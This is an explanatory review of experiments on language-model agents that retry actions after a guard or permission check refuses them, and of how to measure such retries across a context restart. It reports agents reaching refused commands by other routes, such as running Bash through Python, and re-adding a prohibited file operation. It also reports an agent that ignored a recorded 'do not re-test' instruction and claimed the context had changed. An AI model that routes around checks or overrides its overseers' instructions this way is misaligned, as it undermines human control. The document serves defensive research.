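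The researchers introduced an error from outside by sending all five programs the same statement about a load of ore that had never existed. Programs that trusted the source or skipped the trust check stored the statement and tried to act on it about 900 times per run. Programs set to distrust the source rejected it and never tried to act on it. The difference came entirely from the trust setting, which the researchers chose. The programs could not tell whether the statement was true, so distrusting the source would presumably have blocked a true message as well.

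### Waiting for a reserved resource

In another test, the agents needed a resource that was temporarily reserved. The panel handled refusals better than the programs did, stopping after one to three, while the programs kept trying and were refused about 41 times per run. Before the test, the researchers had identified this condition as the one most likely to make their own design look bad.

The panel also worked at a different pace. The simulation kept running while the language model produced each reply, so the model may simply have had fewer opportunities to try again. For this reason, Marsden and colleagues don't claim that it understood the refusal and acted on it. Other models may not stop retrying after a refusal. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small language models and found that, among four candidate actions, the probability of repeating a failed call rose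 from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

A good agent that stops after a refusal also has to find out when the reservation has expired, so that it can try again. The programs never stopped trying, and they hauled the ore soon after the reservation ended. The paper doesn't report when the panel hauled it. An agent with few repeated refusals could therefore have finished the job after a long delay, or never finished it.

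The researchers also compared two kinds of refusal message, using only the programs. One group received typed refusals, which gave a specific reason, and the other received a generic failure signal. The group with typed refusals met 41.7 refusals per run on average, and the group with generic signals met 39.0. Both groups made their first successful haul after the reservation at about the same time.

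This result is weak evidence on whether detailed messages help an agent that can use them. The programs had no decision step that read refusals, so similar counts were to be expected. Nobody ran the comparison with the panel. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open language models and found that how the same error feedback was delivered could change whether a model retried, corrected the call or stopped.

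The ledger accepted 16 acts in every run with typed refusals and 24 in every run with generic ones. Marsden and colleagues traced the difference to the type of message but couldn't explain how message type could affect programs that don't read refusals. The result rules out the claim that more detail always helps, but without a known mechanism it isn't a reason to prefer vague messages.

### What the ledger does and does not guarantee

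The ledger guarantees that no invalid act enters the accepted history. The false messages tested this guarantee, as the programs made 5,455 invalid attempts and the ledger refused all of them. The check doesn't depend on what an agent knows, so a restarted agent that has forgotten everything gets the same protection as one with a perfect memory.

The ledger does not limit how often an agent tries. Hundreds of refused hauls left the settlement unchanged, but they took up the program's time all week. For a language-model agent, each attempt would also use tokens and fill the context with refusals, which might trigger the next compaction sooner. Preventing this requires a separate mechanism, such as a harness that detects the same refusal several times in a row, or a check on what enters the agent's memory.

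The ledger also doesn't ensure that the agents do their jobs. In one experiment, the researchers removed the step that decides which observations become lasting beliefs. Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000. Every accepted act was still valid, but accepted acts fell from 16.7 per run to 5.7. The programs drew less water, and the settlement ended the week with a larger shortage. This is also a reason not to preserve everything for a successor, although the programs select relevant beliefs much more crudely than a language model does.

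An obvious objection is that the researchers built the ledger to refuse invalid acts and then found that it refused them. They reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and people still need to test whether a particular database does so under load. That is a fair defence of the results on invalid acts, which the experiment tested heavily. But it did not test whether the ledger ever accepts a false report of completed work, because all 2,581 of the panel's reports of completing a duty were true. Marsden and colleagues themselves distinguish between the tested and untested properties.

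The 21 quiet runs are also weak evidence, for a similar reason. They include the runs with 44,000 beliefs, which shows that a badly impaired program may not attempt anything invalid. The ledger's ability to refuse invalid attempts did not affect those results.

### Three runs in one designed world

Three runs per condition are enough to show that a large effect, such as 41 refusals against one, can happen, but too few to reliably estimate the rate of rare events. If a restarted panel caused an accepted duplicate in one run out of ten, three runs would include no accepted duplicates about 73% of the time. The programs' near-identical results add less certainty than they seem to, because the three runs share one design and one settlement.

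The panel used one model at one speed. The researchers had started a trial with a different model but stopped it when the pace of the panel's actions changed about sixfold. They regard pace as part of what they are testing, so they make no claims about other models or about this one at another speed. They also replaced five of the twelve panel runs because they couldn't be sure which model had answered. The later runs used a stricter check.

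The researchers have a stake in the subject because Taniwha AI sells an engine for AI agents that shares belief graphs, overnight memory consolidation and trust settings for each source with the tested programs. But the paper reports that the sleep routine made the programs worse and that a plain language model handled refusals better. A company wouldn't choose to advertise these results, so selective reporting seems less likely. Outsiders can't yet rerun the experiments because the company hasn't released the test software. It has published digital fingerprints of the result files, which let others check whether anyone later altered the files, but not whether the experiments were sound. AI systems did part of the building, testing and writing under human direction.

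None of the agents tried to get around the ledger, but in Copperhollow they had no other way to act. A coding agent with command-line access can often reach the same file or database by several routes, and a ledger protects only the routes that go through it.

The researchers tested restarts and reserved resources in separate runs, so no agent was refused, lost its context and then faced the same choice again. This is the most important gap in the evidence on repeated refusals. The programs would probably have retried with or without a restart, because they never used refusals to decide what to do. If the panel stopped because the refusal was in its context, killing it would have removed that reason. Whether it tried again would then depend on whether the ledger's disclosures to the new session included the refusal.

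## Measuring refused actions that are tried again after a restart

The settlement experiment did not establish whether a restart makes an agent repeat refused actions. A limited search of research preprints found no study that counts such repeats across a restart of a language-model agent. Several studies count repeats within a single run, and their methods provide most of what is needed to count them across a restart.

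Researchers can measure these retries by comparing the actions that the environment or a permission check refused before the restart with those refused after it. They have to log both sets, decide which calls match, and exclude retries that made sense because something had changed.

### What to record at each refusal

Each entry in the harness's log needs the tool, its arguments, the reason for the refusal and the part of the environment's state on which that reason depends. For the billing program, an entry might look like this:

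```yaml
tool: run_command
arguments: {command: "empty-database test"}
reason: Other people use this database
relevant_state: {database: test, shared: true}
```

The last field shows whether the refusal still applies, like `holds_while` in the earlier sample record. Unlike that record, this log must stay where the agent can't read it, or every agent in the experiment would have a record of its refusals.

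*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that keeps a similar log. The guard checks each proposed tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. For each denial, it records the rules that failed, the supporting evidence and a code identifying the state of the database at that moment. The researchers replayed these logs and reproduced all 7,720 of the guard's decisions.

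Timeouts and software faults belong in a separate list. In one set of tests, the guard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software connecting it to the environment.

### Which calls count as the same

The simplest rule counts a repeat only when two calls match character for character. Gumaan calls the resulting rate the exact repeat rate. Gumaan also reports a canonical repeat rate, for which software first puts each call's named arguments in a standard order, so that `send(to='Ana', text='Hi')` matches `send(text='Hi', to='Ana')`.

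Both rules miss near-repeats. In one of Gumaan's runs, an agent couldn't save a file because it had written the content in a form the tool did not accept. When the harness blocked exact repeats of the call, the agent kept the faulty content and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the new calls no longer matched the old one even though the fault remained.

Matching is harder when an agent can reach the same object in several ways. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a study by government AI institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed one of the tools that agents used to solve hacking puzzles. Agents without the tool for Bash, a command-line language, often ran Bash commands from Python scripts. An agent could retry a refused command in the same way, so for coding agents the researcher has to compare what the calls would do. For example, emptying the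 test database is the same action whether the agent types a command or writes a script.

A rule this broad can also match calls that don't repeat the refused action. A call with a corrected argument uses the same tool on the same object, but it may be a proper response to the refusal. Sankar and colleagues count such edited calls separately from identical ones. It would be sensible to set the matching rule before the experiment, report the count of identical calls beside the broader count, and have people check a sample of matches without knowing which kind of restart each agent had.

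### When trying again makes sense

Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the agent should do next. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the call. If the error names a wrong value, the agent should correct it, and if nothing can fix the problem, the agent should stop and tell the user. They prescribe no single response for a fourth group because the right one depends on context. A measure that counts every retry as a mistake would penalise an agent for handling temporary failures correctly.

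The denials in *LEANGUARD* show how often this matters. The guard's rules accounted for 1,613 denials in a simulation of customer service:

| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use a tool from its own set | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change the argument values | 252 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
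| Nothing, because the rules did not allow the action | 153 |

In 483 cases, the agent could make the same call again once it had completed the missing step or got approval. In the remaining 344, repeating the call could achieve nothing.

Sankar and colleagues also tracked what the agent did after each denial. When the guard's message stated only that the call had not been run, the agent repeated the call and was denied again after 30% of denials. When the message included the reason, this fell to 22%, while the share of denials after which the agent met the requirement, repeated the call and was approved rose from 4% to 7%. A single count of retries would have combined these opposite changes.

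A retry is futile if the reason for the refusal still holds when the agent tries again. This depends on the environment, not on the agent's reasoning. For example, a successor might try to empty the database without checking anything, just after the project has moved to a private copy. That retry isn't futile, but only by luck. To find out whether the agent had a good reason to retry, a researcher would have to see whether it checked the database first.

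### The ratios and a worked example

Let $R$ be the set of distinct actions refused before the restart and $A$ the list of refused attempts after it. $M$ contains the attempts in $A$ that match an action in $R$, and $D$ contains the distinct actions they match. $F$ contains the futile attempts in $M$. Vertical bars mean the number of items.

$$\text{repeat share} = \frac{|M|}{|A|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|D|}{|R|}$$

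$$\text{attempts per repeated action} = \frac{|M|}{|D|} \qquad \text{futile share} = \frac{|F|}{|A|}$$

The following example is invented. An agent met six distinct refusals before a restart:

| Action refused before the restart | Matching refused attempts afterwards | Had the condition changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the test database | 3 | No |
| Edit the invoice test | 2 | No |
| Install a package from the internet | 1 | Yes: network access is now on, but this package is not on the approved list |
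| Push changes to the main branch | 1 | Yes: a reviewer has approved them, but the branch is now closed for a release |
| Delete the log folder | 0 | No |
| Read the payment password | 0 | No |

After the restart, the agent made ten refused attempts: the seven in the table and three that matched nothing earlier. The repeat share is therefore 7/10, or 70%. The agent retried four of the six earlier actions, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%, and it made 7/4 = 1.75 attempts per repeated action. Two of the seven repeat attempts followed a changed condition. The other five were futile, so the futile share is 5/10, or 50%.

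The five futile attempts involve only two of the actions. Leaving out the other two attempts lowers coverage from 67% to 33% and raises attempts per repeated action from 1.75 to 2.5, so every ratio is worth calculating with and without those two attempts.

Coverage is the best of these ratios for studying lost memory. When the successor first tries to empty the database, its context may not include the earlier refusal. By its second try, its context contains a new refusal, so the restart no longer explains the repeat. The number of attempts per repeated action therefore mostly shows how an agent responds to refusals it can still read.

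These ratios exclude successful retries, because $A$ contains only refused attempts. If the package had installed correctly, the agent would have made good use of the change, and the researcher would need to count that separately. Ratios from a single run are also imprecise. Even if the six actions were independent, the 95% interval for a coverage of four out of six would run from about 30% to 90%.

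The joint exercise defined repetition differently. Seah and colleagues counted a run as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with identical arguments for at least three consecutive turns. They found this in 12.4% of runs with one model and 28.9% with another. The rule can detect an agent that is stuck, but it would miss an action refused once before a restart and once after it. It also ignores whether the calls failed. In their own example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which might be real progress in a text game.

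Some harnesses also limit how many repeats a researcher can observe. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) had to stop if they repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page or took three invalid actions in a row. A low number of attempts per action could come from such a stopping rule, so all agents in a comparison need the same rule.

### Why an identical context leads to the same call

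Gumaan's main test of repetition used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 24 tasks in a simulated office. The model could search contacts, write files and manage a calendar, with at most six steps per task. It used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. The table gives the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure in the same run. These failures include malformed calls as well as refusals.

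| What the harness did after a failed call | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept everything, but blocked failed calls during decoding | 8% | 12% | 42% |
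| Used both the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed step | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The canonical and exact rates were the same in every row. Blocking compares the text the model is producing with a list of failed calls and stops the model from completing any of them. The few repeats that remained were all malformed calls that the harness could not read. With only 24 tasks, the lower repeat rates for the instruction and for the description alone could be due to chance. The paper later says that the instruction increased repetition, which contradicts these figures.

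The block cut repetition by about three quarters but left the number of solved tasks unchanged. The instruction clearly increased the number of solved tasks, with no clear change in repetition.

Deleting the failed step caused the most repetition because it returned the model to the same context. With greedy decoding, the model's action is a fixed function of its context, $a = f(C)$. If $a$ fails and the harness deletes it, the context is $C$ again, so the model repeats $a$ until the run ends. If one step succeeds and the next five fail in the same way, four of the five failures are repeats, or 80%. The observed rate is therefore close to the highest that six steps allow.

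A restarted agent must repeat itself if its context is identical and its model is deterministic. In practice, a new date, a changed file or a handoff note can change the context, and most agents generate text with some randomness. But an experimenter could accidentally make the context identical and the model deterministic by restoring the original files, clearing the context and using greedy decoding. The agent would then repeat every refused action, and coverage would be 100% even for an agent that could use a record of refusals if it had one.

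### The text of the failed call

Keeping the failed call in the context can encourage repetition too. Gumaan measured this by comparing the probability that a model assigns to a failed call $a$ before and after the call and its error message $o$ enter the context $C$:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of producing the call. If the error message works as intended, the call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. On average, $G$ was negative for all six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

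To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The call with this neutral reply still accounted for 83% of the effect, so the main cause was the models copying text they could see. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

Because of this effect, a refusal log that quotes each refused command might lead a small model to copy it, so a description such as "emptying the test database" may be safer. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and nobody has shown that it exists in the much larger models that run most coding agents. An experiment could test both wordings.

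### Fewer repeats and more recoveries

The counts in *LEANGUARD* cover larger models and actual denials by a permission check. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. A bare denial contained only the fact that the agent's call had not run. A denial with feedback also included the rule the agent had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

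A recovery is a denied action that the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement. "Ratio" is the number of blocked calls per distinct action.

| Model size (parameters) | Bare denial: blocked calls / distinct actions | Ratio | Recoveries | Feedback: blocked calls / distinct actions | Ratio | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 426 / 307 | 1.4 | 5 | 383 / 276 | 1.4 | 5 |
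| 2 billion | 271 / 141 | 1.9 | 8 | 144 / 104 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 4 billion | 91 / 56 | 1.6 | 9 | 62 / 42 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 9 billion | 88 / 57 | 1.5 | 9 | 57 / 46 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 27 billion | 107 / 59 | 1.8 | 3 | 73 / 58 | 1.3 | 10 |
| All | 983 / 620 | 1.6 | 34 | 719 / 526 | 1.4 | 48 |

The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions after bare denials. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions. Feedback did not change the smallest model's ratio of blocked calls to distinct actions or its number of recoveries.

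The drop in blocked calls is more convincing because recoveries also rose, from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions. If feedback had only made agents give up sooner, they would not have completed more actions. The share of tasks solved rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the simulated customer could respond differently each time, so some differences between conditions arose before the guard had denied anything. None of these agents lost its context, so the study measures the effect of an explanation on agents that can still read it.

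### Four arms for a restart experiment

To measure the effect of a restart, a researcher could stop an agent after several refusals and continue the same task under four conditions:

| Arm | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| No reset | The full history |
| Reset without a record | The original request and the current files |
| Reset with facts only | The same, plus a note on findings and finished work |
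| Reset with a refusal log | The same note, plus each refused action, the reason and the condition under which it holds |

Every arm should start from a copy of the same point in the run and allow the same number of further steps. Zhuang and colleagues did something similar in one comparison, giving agents identical copies of the context and workspace from a failed run. The notes in the last two arms should also be about equally long, so that length does not explain the difference. Every arm should include the user's standing rules, because summaries often drop them and a missing rule could cause new refusals.

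Comparing the last two arms shows whether a refusal log helps beyond an ordinary account of the work. The facts-only arm matters because an agent that knows what is finished may have no reason to retry some of the refused actions.

The no-reset arm is necessary because agents repeat failed and refused actions even with their history intact, as the runs by Gumaan and Sankar and colleagues show. If coverage is 67% after a reset and 50% without one, the reset accounts for only 17 percentage points. If a model tends to copy failed calls that it can see, a reset might even reduce repetition by removing them.

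*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports a small test on 20 tasks that agents had failed in five earlier attempts. In one group, the harness could give the agent a fresh context while keeping its files, and did so in 18 of the 20 attempts. This group solved no tasks, and agents without the intervention solved only one of the 20. Compared with that baseline, the group's result is little evidence that the resets were harmful.

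A low count of repeats may only mean that the agent did less. An agent that stops after two steps can't repeat many refused actions, and the language-model panel in the settlement met few refusals, perhaps partly because it replied slowly. The repeat share can also mislead, because it falls when an agent meets many new refusals, even if it repeats just as many refused actions. Researchers should also report the total number of actions, the tasks completed and how often the agent again reached a point where a refused action was a tempting choice.

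More varied tool calls do not necessarily mean better work either. When Seah and colleagues increased the randomness of one model's output, the model made about 142% more distinct tool calls, but its average score fell by 39%.

The counts would be easier to interpret if each refused action had a permitted alternative, so that a good agent could finish the task without repeating it. In some tasks, the condition behind the refusal should also change after the restart, making the refused action both permitted and necessary. An agent that treats every refusal as permanent would get a low repeat count but fail those tasks.

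Experimenters would also need to run several continuations from each stopping point. Woo and colleagues cite earlier research in which success rates on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs. A difference of that size between two arms could easily be noise.

### A recorded failure that an agent kept testing

A refusal log might not be enough, judging by a report from Amazon. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve two book recommendation systems. Over twelve weeks, the agents ran more than 220 experiments with changes to the systems' settings or training code, and kept the changes that improved the results.

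In one system, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) made the model fit its training examples too closely. The researchers recorded this in a file that the agent read, with the instruction "do not re-test". The agent still tested the setting at least six times across several runs. According to Chandran and colleagues, it justified retests by claiming that the context was different this time.

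These were failed experiments rather than refused actions, since nothing stopped the agent from running them. The agent's excuse may sometimes have been right, because the researchers changed the type of data during the project and deliberately retested some earlier design choices on a larger dataset. They don't report which of the 100-epoch tests followed a relevant change, so the number of futile repeats is unknown.

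The other system provides a case closer to a refusal. Its agent put the same prohibited file operation back into its code six times in four iterations. But the agent may not have received usable feedback, because a second agent that was supposed to review the code had returned unreadable output on 14 consecutive calls during one campaign. The researchers replaced the reviewer with an agent that corrected the code directly, and report no further iterations lost to poor communication between agents.

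Chandran and colleagues say that keeping a record made repeated failures less frequent, but they did not run the agents without one. The agents tested a bad setting six times in more than 150 experiments, which shows that a written warning can fail, but not how many repeats it prevented.
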